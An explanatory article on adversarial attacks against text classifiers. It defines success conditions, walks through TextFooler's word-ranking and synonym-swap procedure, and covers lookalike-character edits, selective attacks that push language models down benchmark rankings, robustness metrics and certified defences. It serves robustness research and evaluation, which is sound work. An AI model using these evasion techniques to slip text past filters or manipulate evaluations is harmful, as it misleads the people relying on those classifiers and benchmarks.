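# The purposes of adversarial attacks on text classifiers: measuring robustness, forcing outputs, and finding over-sensitivity and over-stability

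## What an attack on a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label, or sometimes several, from a fixed set. An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a procedure for finding a text that the classifier labels wrongly, usually by editing a text that it labels correctly. Researchers in machine learning and computer security have published such attacks since 2004, for different purposes. Some want to measure how robust a classifier is. Others want to make it return a wrong label, perhaps a particular one, or to find where its output changes too much or too little when the wording changes.

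### What the classifier computes

A spam filter is an everyday example of a text classifier. It takes in an email, computes a score for each of two labels, spam and not-spam, and returns the label with the higher score.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, works through the arithmetic of classifying a film review as positive or negative. The review calls the film hokey but enjoyable overall. The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. It reduces the review to six numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant of 0.1. A real system learns the weights from examples that people have labelled.

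| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Words on a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" (1 if yes) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| First- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contains "!" (1 if yes) | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The sum, z, is 0.83. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. That leaves 0.30 for negative, so the classifier returns "positive". With more than two labels, the classifier computes one score per label and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It then returns the label with the highest probability. A neural classifier learns its features from data instead of using six that a person picked, but its last step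 is usually the same.

An attacker needs only the table to attack this classifier. Suppose someone replaces "great" in the review with "terrific", which is missing from the list of positive words. The count in the first row drops from 3 to 2, the sum falls to −1.67, and the probability of "positive" falls to 0.16. The classifier now returns "negative" for a review whose meaning has not changed.

The classifier can also make the opposite mistake, keeping its prediction when the meaning changes. With the same weights, it gives the sentence "This film was enjoyable." a probability of about 0.98 of being positive. If "hardly" is on neither list, adding it before "enjoyable" leaves the probability at about 0.98, with a slight rise because the text is one word longer.

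Large language models now do the same job without any training on the task. The user writes a prompt that describes the labels, adds the text and asks for a decision. In the basic arrangement, described in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), the model answers in ordinary words and the surrounding program maps those words to a label. Newer services, called *typed decision models*, take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) found that one of these models, given only a prompt, could replace the predictor from the original paper on 12 of 46 test sets. Training on the task's own labels remained the most accurate option. OpenAI made such a service generally available in October 2026, after a public beta, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).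 *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models of this type, had already appeared in September. For an attacker, these systems resemble trained classifiers because they take in text and give back one label from a known set.

### The basic terms

The model under attack is the *victim model*. The *true label* of a text is the label a careful human reader would give it after any edits. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has built or altered on purpose so that the victim model's prediction differs from the true label.

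The words "as it now stands" matter. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the early work on text, use a formula that carries over from research on images. The model f labels the original input x correctly, so f(x) = y. The attacker adds a perturbation η to get x′ = x + η, and succeeds if

f(x′) ≠ y, or, in the stricter version, f(x′) = y′ for some chosen y′ ≠ y.

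An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong label counts as success and *targeted* if only a particular wrong label does. With only two labels, the two kinds are the same. The formula compares the new prediction with the old label y, which works only if the edit leaves the true label unchanged. Zhang and colleagues impose that as a separate condition. The "terrific" edit satisfies both the formula and the condition. The "hardly enjoyable" edit satisfies neither, because it changes the true label but not the prediction. The classifier is just as wrong in both cases, and a definition that compares the prediction with the current true label covers both.

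*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the open-source attack library TextAttack, uses the term *adversarial perturbation* only for a change to a harmless input, and notes that a person can also write an adversarial example from scratch. Most research concerns perturbations because the original text comes with a known label.

These attacks change only the input to a model that has already been trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, calls this an *evasion attack* and distinguishes it from *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

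The *perturbation set* is the collection of all altered versions of a text that an attack is allowed to try. For example, a researcher might allow any word to be swapped for one of five listed synonyms. Each word then has six possibilities, counting the original, so a 20-word sentence has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. That is too many to run through a model, so an attack also needs a search method. A failed attack proves little on its own, because either the set contains no adversarial example or the search missed it.

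The success of the search depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each input value, how quickly the model's error would grow if that value rose slightly. In the film-review classifier, the weights serve this purpose. Anyone who can read the table knows that adding a word from the negative list lowers the score by 5 points and that removing a positive word lowers it by 2.5. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which Vassilev and colleagues note may be a confidence score or only the label. This makes a large difference in practice, because a score shows whether each edit has brought the text closer to the boundary between labels, while a label alone shows no progress until it flips.

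Vassilev and colleagues also recognise *gray-box* attacks, where the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since these need only the interface that ordinary users have. They say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case and evaluate defences.

Attacks also differ in the size of the unit they edit. At the character level, the attacker swaps, drops, adds or replaces single characters. Zhang and colleagues reproduce an example that changes "terrible" to "terrib1e", with the digit one in place of the letter l. At the word level, the attacker usually replaces a word with a synonym, but may also insert or delete words. At the sentence level, the attacker adds a sentence or paraphrases one. A character edit often works because it turns a word the model has learned about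 into a string that appeared rarely or never in its training data. A synonym can leave the text looking entirely normal, which makes the attack harder to detect, but it is also more likely to change the meaning.

### Why the image recipe does not carry over

Attacks on text are older than the vocabulary for them. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against spam filters to two papers of 2004, while the term "adversarial example" comes from work on image classifiers that Christian Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013. Most of the early mathematics belongs to images as well, and there the recipe is short. To the computer a picture is a grid of numbers. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, computes

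x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the model's error on image x with label y, ∇ₓ J is its gradient, and ε is a small number that the attacker chooses. In words, the method moves every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever direction increases the error. In a well-known demonstration, a little deliberate noise of this general kind leads a classifier to label a photograph of a pig as an airliner, and a person looking at the two photographs cannot tell them apart.

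The number ε defines the perturbation set, which contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. It also keeps the change invisible, which more or less guarantees that the true label stays the same, because a picture that still looks exactly like the pig is still a picture of a pig. A researcher who attacks a million images this way doesn't need to ask anyone whether each one still shows the same thing.

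Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot move "good" slightly towards "bad". Neural networks convert words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient on those. But a small step along the gradient normally lands at a point that corresponds to no word. The nearest real word may be the original one, or one that does not fit the sentence. The attacker can still use the gradient to help choose which words to replace, but has to find the replacements by searching through actual words or characters.

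Edits to text are also visible. The TextAttack developers say that two sequences of text cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same. Some encoding-level edits are exceptions, such as replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а" that looks the same on the screen, but readers can see an ordinary typo or synonym. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) adds that edits tend to make the text less natural, and a spelling checker may undo a misspelling before it reaches the model.

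The most serious difference is that a small edit to a text can change its meaning. Altering one pixel does not turn a cat into another animal, as Zhang and colleagues observe, but deleting one negation can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. The number of edits is therefore a poor substitute for ε. "I would not recommend it" differs from "I would recommend it" by one word but means the opposite, and a good paraphrase may keep the meaning of a sentence while changing almost every word.

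Researchers have had to replace invisibility with other criteria, which TextAttack groups by the kind of similarity they use. Some attacks aim for visual similarity, changing only a few characters so that the new text looks almost like the original. Others aim for semantic similarity by paraphrasing the original. Neither approach guarantees that the true label stays the same, so an attack on text needs explicit constraints on what an edit may do, and a person or another model has to judge whether the label still applies.

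### Three purposes

Zhang and colleagues open their survey by listing what researchers have used adversarial examples for. The first purpose is to evaluate neural networks by fooling them with perturbations that people cannot perceive. This description fits images better than text, since the survey also describes edits to text as visible. For a text classifier, "imperceptible" is better read as meaning that the edit doesn't change the true label. The evaluation then measures how often such edits make the model misclassify the text.

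Another purpose is to change a network's output intentionally. The attacker wants the changed output itself, as when a spammer needs a message to be classified as not-spam. The attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one.

The remaining purpose is to find *over-sensitivity* and *over-stability*. A model is over-sensitive when its prediction changes although the true label does not, as with "terrific". It is over-stable when its prediction stays the same although the true label has changed, as with "hardly enjoyable", or although the evidence for the label is gone. This work produces a description of the model's mistakes, which a success rate alone does not provide.

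Zhang and colleagues group this kind of detection with finding defences against attack. The two often go together, but they are separate tasks, since a researcher can discover that a classifier ignores "hardly" without knowing how to fix it. Later in the survey, they reduce the reasons for generating adversarial examples to two, attack and defence. Attack means examining how robust the network is, and defence means using the examples to make it more robust. In this shorter list, forcing an output and looking for over-stability are not separate purposes. The longer list is more useful because it separates studies that would count different edits as a success.

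The purposes can conflict because an edit that serves one may be useless for another. Deleting a "not" spoils a measurement of robustness, which is valid only if the true label stays the same. The same deletion is useful in a search for over-stability, where the aim is to find changes in meaning that don't change the model's prediction. The remedies can conflict too, since a model that has learned to ignore small edits may also ignore those that reverse the meaning.

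## How the purpose of an attack sets the test of success

For every altered text it tries, an attack program needs a rule for whether to stop or keep searching. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, gave that rule a form that fits most attacks on text. The attack begins with a text x that the model f classifies correctly, and searches for an altered text x′ that satisfies all of the following:

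G(f, x′), C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′).

G is the *goal function*, a yes-or-no test of whether the attack has achieved its aim. Each C is a *constraint*, a yes-or-no test of whether the alteration is acceptable. The goal function depends on the model's output, while a constraint compares the original and altered texts, usually without using the model. According to Morris and colleagues, the purpose of the attack determines G, and different uses also require different constraints.

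### A three-label example

An invented classifier makes the differences easy to check. It sorts restaurant comments into negative, neutral and positive by adding up a score for each label and returning the label with the highest score. Neutral starts at 0.5 and the other two labels at 0. The word "meal" adds 0.6 to negative, and "dreadful" adds 3 to it. "Dire" subtracts 0.3 from negative, and "lousy" does the same but also adds 0.9 to positive. All other words, including "not", add nothing.

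| Text | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meal was dreadful | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0 | negative | negative |
| The meal was dire | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | neutral | negative |
| The meal was lousy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | positive | negative |
| The meal was not dreadful | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0 | negative | neutral |
| meal | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | negative | none |

A dire or lousy meal is still bad, so those edits don't change the true label. "Not dreadful" is faint praise at most, so it makes the comment neutral. A reader can't judge the sentiment from the word "meal" alone.

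A classifier could learn odd scores like these from reviews in which unhappy customers wrote "meal" more often than happy ones did and "lousy" mostly described the weather. For the original comment, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities of 0.93 for negative, 0.04 for neutral and 0.03 for positive.

### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with an edit to the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18.

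A *semantics* constraint requires the edit to preserve the meaning, so changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates it. Preserving the meaning normally preserves the true label too, but not always. For a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but may change its true label. In the restaurant example, "dire" and "lousy" satisfy a semantics constraint and "not dreadful" violates it.

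A *grammaticality* constraint excludes edits that introduce grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker would need this constraint, because the paper still has to read like competent English.

An *overlap* constraint limits how far the two texts may differ character by character. A version of Shakespeare's line full of stray symbols and digits violates it. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Like a count of changed words, this distance can mislead. Replacing "dreadful" with "dire" takes six edits, while inserting "not" and a space takes four. A limit of five would rule out "dire", which preserves the true label, but allow "not", which changes it.

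A *non-suspicion* constraint requires the text to look unaltered. Starting Shakespeare's line with "Am I gonna" keeps the grammar and the meaning, but a reader may well suspect tampering. How strict the constraint should be depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a child's homework could look strange in an academic paper. Sometimes the constraint does not apply. People who download an illegally shared PDF may know that the uploader altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it.

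A program cannot check meaning directly, so it relies on proxies, such as a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the old word and the new one. These proxies are weak. Morris and colleagues asked people to judge the output of two well-known attacks, and the judges found that many of the edits had changed the meaning.

### How TextAttack builds an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library of the same name that builds an attack from four parts: a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method. The transformation produces altered versions of the text, for instance by swapping a word for a near neighbour in an embedding space, deleting a word, or replacing a character with a lookalike. The search method determines which of these versions the program tries and in what order.

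One common search method ranks the words by importance and alters them one at a time, starting with the most important. In the restaurant comment, deleting "dreadful" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.93 to 0.41, and deleting "meal" lowers it only to 0.88, so the search starts with "dreadful". Suppose the transformation offers "dire" and "lousy" as replacements. Either word succeeds if the goal function accepts any wrong label, but only "lousy" succeeds if the label must be "positive".

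The paper breaks down 16 published attacks in this way. Thirteen have an untargeted goal function, and only one of those, DeepWordBug, also has a targeted version. Attacks with different purposes can share parts. TextFooler, a widely used attack, and a procedure called *input reduction* both rank words by importance. TextFooler swaps words for synonyms until the label changes, under constraints on word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity. Input reduction deletes words as long as the label stays the same, with no constraint on meaning or grammar.

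Separating an attack's parts can also show why one attack beats another. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an older attack, GeneticAttack. In their study of constraints, Morris and colleagues ran both attacks' search methods on 1,000 film-review sentences with TextFooler's constraints. GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%, so TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser constraints. However, GeneticAttack's search needed about 3,200 queries to the model per text, while TextFooler's needed 77.

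The library has built-in constraints for semantics, grammaticality and overlap, but none for non-suspicion. Its other constraints restrict which words an attack may change, for example by protecting very common words such as "the".

### What the goal functions test

A goal function in TextAttack checks whether an attack has succeeded. It also scores each altered text, and the search uses these scores to identify which failed attempts came closest. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* lists about a dozen goal functions. Some are for systems that produce text, where an attack might try to change every word of a translation. Three matter most for classifiers.

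*Untargeted classification* succeeds when the model's top label differs from the true label of the original text. In TextAttack's code, the score is 1 minus the probability of the true label, which is 0.66 for "dire" and 0.75 for "lousy". A researcher can instead set a threshold, and the attack succeeds once the probability of the true label falls below it, even if it is still the top label. The invented classifier correctly labels "The meal was awful" as negative, but with a probability of only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack would succeed although the classifier has made no mistake.

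*Targeted classification* succeeds when the model's top label is the one the attacker chose. The score is the probability of that label. With "positive" as the target, "dire" scores 0.25 and "lousy" 0.45. TextAttack's test also passes if the original text's true label is already the target, whatever the model predicts. The TargetedStrict variant tests only the prediction.

*Input reduction* succeeds when the text has shrunk to a set length, one word by default, and the model still returns the original text's true label. TextAttack scores each attempt by the share of words removed and breaks ties by the model's probability for that label.

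None of the listed goal functions tests whether the true label has changed. A researcher looking for over-stability has to try to change the label some other way, for instance with a transformation that replaces words with their antonyms.

Constraints can also express part of an attack's purpose. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, wanted edits that make one language model fail while its competitors keep answering correctly, because such edits could change a model's place in a ranking. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, so each model was in effect a classifier with four labels. An edit succeeded if the target model switched from a right answer to a wrong one and every reference model stayed right. They kept TextAttack's ordinary untargeted goal function and added a custom constraint for the reference models. Without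 that constraint, attacks mostly hurt all the models together. The accuracy changes of the target and the reference models rarely differed by more than 0.05 on average, and Dubrovsky and colleagues had set 0.10 as the minimum for calling an attack selective.

### A success condition for each purpose

Let t(x) be the true label of a text x, and let k be a label the attacker has chosen. The conditions below assume that the model classifies the original text correctly.

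| Aim | Condition on the prediction | Condition on the true label | What succeeds in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get any wrong label | f(x′) ≠ t(x) | t(x′) = t(x) | "dire", "lousy" |
| Get the chosen label k | f(x′) = k | t(x′) ≠ k | "lousy", if k is positive |
| Find over-sensitivity | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | t(x′) = t(x) | "dire", "lousy" |
| Find over-stability when the meaning changes | f(x′) = f(x) | t(x′) ≠ t(x) | "not dreadful" |
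| Find over-stability when the evidence is gone | f(x′) = f(x) | x′ supports no label | "meal" alone |

A program can check the column on predictions by running the model, but not the column on true labels.

The same edits meet the conditions for getting any wrong label and for finding over-sensitivity, because f(x) and t(x) are equal before the edit. But an attacker who wants a wrong label needs only one success per text, whereas someone studying over-sensitivity wants to know which kinds of edit flip the prediction and how often. The over-sensitivity test also does not need labelled data, because it compares two predictions. The CheckList testing method, introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), takes advantage of this. Its *invariance tests* check that the prediction stays the same after edits that should not matter, such as changing a place name. Its *directional expectation tests* use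 edits that should move the prediction in a known direction.

Attacks on classifiers that return several labels need a less strict test of success. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), the attacker tries to make the new set of labels overlap as little as possible with the old one. If a classifier first labels a news article "sport" and "business", an edit that leaves only "business" is a partial success, and one that leaves neither is a complete success.

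### What to compare the prediction with

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that researchers had compared the new prediction with three different things. An attack succeeds under *prediction change* if the new prediction differs from the original prediction, under *corrupted instance* if it differs from the true label of the original text, and under *error region* if it differs from the true label of the altered text. All three definitions agree if the model classifies the original text correctly and the edit doesn't change the true label, as with "dire".

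The three definitions disagree when the true label changes. Like the "hardly enjoyable" film review, "The meal was not dreadful" is a success only under the error-region definition. "The dinner was average" is a success only under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. None of its words has a score, so the classifier correctly returns neutral, but the original was negative in both prediction and fact. As Diochnos and colleagues point out, even a classifier that is always right could look fragile under those two definitions. Such a classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

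They also worked out how much the choice of test matters for a simple classifier, a rule that answers yes only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The inputs are random strings of bits, and each edit flips one bit. Suppose the learned rule lists 20 bits and the correct rule lists only 2. By their formulas, an attacker needs about 10 flips on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 3 on average to reach an input where that answer is wrong. Measuring robustness by prediction change therefore overstates it more than threefold.

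Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. That definition is hard to use in practice because nobody has labelled the altered texts. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition instead. TextAttack's untargeted test also uses the true label of the original text, so it would count "The dinner was average" as a success unless a constraint had already excluded it.

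### The two-by-two grid

If the model classifies the original text correctly, there are four cases, because the true label and the prediction can each stay the same or change.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Correct: "The meal was awful" | **Over-sensitivity**: "The meal was dire" |
| **True label changes** | **Over-stability**: "The meal was not dreadful" | Usually correct: "The dinner was average" |

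The two error cells have several names. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, probed over-sensitivity with "Should-Not-Change" edits and over-stability with "Should-Change" edits. In research on images, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the corresponding inputs sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call them *fickle* and *obstinate*. They also vary the perturbation set with the error, allowing any number of synonym replacements in the search for fickle examples but only one antonym replacement in the search for obstinate ones.

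The cells marked as correct can be misleading. The classifier gets "The meal was awful" right only because it happens to count "meal" as negative, and it would label "The dinner was awful" neutral. With three or more labels, the prediction can also change along with the true label and still be wrong. For example, "The meal was not lousy" is about as neutral as "not dreadful", but the classifier labels it positive. Chen and colleagues' general condition, f(x′) ≠ t(x′), covers this case too.

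If a model's original prediction was wrong, a harmless edit may flip it to the right label. Such corrections can hide instability if only accuracy is measured. In the paper on *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes meaning-preserving edits, swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers from every tested language model but left accuracy almost unchanged.

"Meal" alone is hard to place in the grid because it no longer has a clear true label. A reader who had to pick one would probably say neutral, which would put the case under over-stability. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, and often reduced texts to one or two words that people could not make sense of. Their procedure held the model's prediction fixed and never used the true label. TextAttack's version uses the true label and skips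 texts that the model gets wrong.

Both versions test only the prediction and the length, which can mislead. In the restaurant example, repeatedly deleting the least important word removes "the", "was" and "meal" and leaves "dreadful", which the classifier labels negative with good reason. A program that tried each word on its own would also find "meal", and TextAttack's goal function would accept both, with a higher score for "dreadful". TextAttack's ready-made recipe would not reach "meal" alone, because it is not allowed to delete common words such as "the". A person still has to read the remaining words and decide whether they support the label.

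## Attacks as a measure of robustness

To measure robustness, a researcher attacks a classifier on many texts and reports how often it still returns the right label. The result depends on the classifier, how thoroughly the attack searches, and which texts the researcher chooses, so two careful researchers can report very different figures for the same classifier.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

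Take n test texts with true labels y₁ to yₙ, and let S(xᵢ) be the perturbation set of text xᵢ, counting the unedited text as a member. Every text in S(xᵢ) should still have the true label yᵢ. *Clean accuracy* is the share of the n texts that the model classifies correctly without an attack. *Robust accuracy* is stricter:

robust accuracy = (number of texts with f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) ÷ n.

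A single misclassified version costs the model the whole text. Since S(xᵢ) can have quadrillions of members, researchers usually run an attack and report the *accuracy under attack*, the share of the n texts that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to flip. Many papers call this figure robust accuracy too. The *attack success rate* has a different denominator, because an attack normally skips texts that the model already gets wrong:

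attack success rate = (texts flipped to a wrong label) ÷ (texts classified correctly before the attack).

One converts into the other:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Suppose a classifier labels 860 of 1,000 film reviews correctly, and an attack flips its predictions on 745 of those. The attack success rate is 745/860, or 86.6%. The classifier still gets 115 of the 1,000 reviews right, so its accuracy under attack is 11.5%.

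Mixing up the two denominators can change a ranking. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) proposed a training method that limits how sharply a network's output can bend as its input changes. On Yahoo questions from ten topics, one of their classifiers scored 63.3% without an attack and 90.7% under one. The second figure is higher because it covers only 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly, so it is 1 minus the attack success rate. As a share of all texts, the accuracy under attack is about 0.633 × 0.907, or 57.4%.

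The best rival defence scored 72.8% without the attack and 67.3% under it. If the 67.3% also covers only correctly classified texts, the rival's accuracy under attack is 49.0%, and the new method leads by about 8 points instead of the published 23.4. If it covers all texts, the rival leads by about 10 points. This second reading is possible, since every rival in the comparison scores lower under attack than without one.

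### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack shows that the model fails on an edited version of one text, and anyone can submit that version to check. A failed attack shows much less, because it may have missed an edit that would have worked. In the restaurant example, a program that tries only "awful" as a replacement for "dreadful" will report that the classifier withstood the attack, even if "dire" would have changed the output.

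Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a researcher runs a second attack on the same perturbation set and counts a text as misclassified when either attack succeeds, the measured accuracy cannot rise. The bound holds only if the edits don't change a text's true label.

A bound from below requires a mathematical proof, or *certificate*, that no member of the perturbation set fools the model. For one model, one set of texts and one perturbation set, the figures always come in this order:

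clean accuracy ≥ accuracy under attack ≥ robust accuracy ≥ certified accuracy.

Robust accuracy describes the worst case, which can be far from the typical one. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, measured both. They made at least 100 edited versions of each text at each of several strengths of editing and tested them on classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook. In one comparison, with the lightest edits, the classifier got 90.1% of the edited versions right on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the texts. At the next strength, these figures fell to 84.5% and 13.5%. The average may matter more to someone whose customers make typing mistakes, but someone who expects a patient attacker needs the worst case.

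Chen, Gao and colleagues also object to judging a model by one kind of attack. Their toolkit, RobTest, covers eight kinds of edit, including typos, lookalike characters, synonyms, new sentence structures and irrelevant additions, and reports a score for each. A model can withstand one kind of edit and fail another, so anyone reporting a single robustness score needs to state which kind it measures.

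### TextFooler, step by step

Researchers have most often measured robustness with TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is a black-box attack that relies on the model's output probabilities.

1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the true label falls. If the deletion flips the label, it adds the rise in the probability of the new label. It sorts the words by this score and drops common ones such as "the" and "when", since replacing those tends to ruin the grammar.
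2. **Find synonyms.** For the most important word, it collects up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding space designed to bring synonyms together. A candidate needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word, on a scale where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.
3. **Filter them.** It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the text and keeps it only if a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new text as similar enough to the old one.
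4. **Replace.** If any candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the true label most and goes back to step 2 with the next word. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

The search is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best replacement for the current word and never revises it. This saves many queries but can miss words that work only in combination.

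Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each of several datasets. One of the models they targeted was BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. The team had trained it further for each task. The success rates in the table are calculated from the two accuracies using the conversion above.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
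|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older kinds of network did worse. A convolutional network's accuracy on the full film reviews fell from 89.2% to 0.0% after the attack changed 3.5% of the words. In the fake-news task, the attack easily made real articles look fake, but making fake articles look real was much harder. The combined figure of 19.3% does not show this difference.

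These numbers describe models from 2019, and human judges later found that many of TextFooler's edits change the meaning. But the same experiments show how loose an upper bound can be. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random instead of ranking them, BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Someone who had only the random version would have considered BERT fairly robust. TextFooler's figure can also overestimate robustness, since GeneticAttack's slower search succeeded more often under the same constraints.

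Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered BERT's accuracy further, to 6.2%. Without the filter, the set of allowed perturbations is larger, so the lower figure is not a tighter bound on the same quantity.

### Attacking afresh or reusing a fixed set

TextFooler builds new adversarial texts for every model it attacks. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that instead tests every model on the same texts. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. The five include classifying sentiment, detecting duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

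Wang, Xu and colleagues applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, typos, paraphrases and distracting additions, to GLUE's development texts. The word-level attacks need a model to search against, so the researchers used three stand-ins, or *surrogates*: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an adversarial text only if it fooled all three. They also dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, had people remove texts whose label was no longer correct, and added examples that people had written in earlier projects. The final test set has 4,978 examples. ELECTRA, which they did not use to select examples, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.69 on the adversarial ones.

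The fall from 93.16 to 41.69 does not measure ELECTRA's robust accuracy. The texts in the adversarial set were selected because they fool similar models, so the result does not show on what share of ordinary texts an attacker could change ELECTRA's prediction. Nobody searched for edits that fool ELECTRA in particular, so a slightly different edit might have fooled it even on the texts it classified correctly.

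Adversarial texts written to fool one model are usually much less effective against others. Jin and colleagues tested models on film reviews that had all fooled a different model, and they classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. The filter in Adversarial GLUE selects for texts that do transfer, which makes the set harder but also ties it to weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa share. A model with a very different design could score well only because it has different weaknesses.

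Fixed sets do have advantages. Every model is tested on the same texts, so a difference in score cannot come from a search that happened to go better against one model. People can check each text once, and testing a new model takes one query per text instead of hundreds. A fixed set works well for comparing how models handle a known collection of hard cases. Researchers who want to compare models' robustness against an attacker who adapts have to run the attack afresh on each model, with the same perturbation set and query budget.

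Adversarial GLUE also mixes purposes. Its examples from CheckList test whether a model notices negation and the order of events, so part of the score depends on reacting to a change in wording rather than ignoring one. Wang, Xu and colleagues break the results down by type of edit, which is more informative than the overall score.

### Certificates as the bound from below

A certificate for word substitutions guarantees that the classifier will label a particular text correctly, whichever of its words are swapped for synonyms listed in a particular table. The guarantee holds even against attacks not yet invented, as long as they use only swaps from the table. It does not cover typos, paraphrases or unlisted synonyms.

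There are too many versions to check one by one, so early proof methods used *interval bound propagation*, which computes the range of values each layer of the network could produce and passes it to the next layer. This requires access to the network's internals, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove much.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) presents a method that treats the model as a black box. It replaces the original classifier with a *smoothed* one, which makes many random versions of a text, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. To make each version, it replaces each word with one drawn from a set of up to 100 related words.

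The proof relies on the overlap between these sets. Suppose an attacker swaps "dreadful" for "dire", and 90 of the 100 random replacements for "dreadful" are also replacements for "dire". Nine times out of ten, the random step could have produced the same text from either word, so the share of votes for any label can differ by at most 0.1. For several words, the overlaps multiply. If q₁, q₂, … are the smallest overlaps between each word's set and those of its synonyms, no combination of swaps can move a vote share by more than

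q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × …

In the worst case, the correct label loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the smoothed classifier is safe on this text if the correct label leads by more than 2q.

If a text has three replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.9, then q = 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If 80% of the random versions are classified as negative and 20% as positive, the lead is 0.6. This is more than 2q = 0.542, so the text is certified. A fourth such word would raise 2q to 0.688, and the certificate would fail even though there may be no successful attack. This is why certified accuracy is a lower bound. In practice, the vote shares are estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, for instance 1%.

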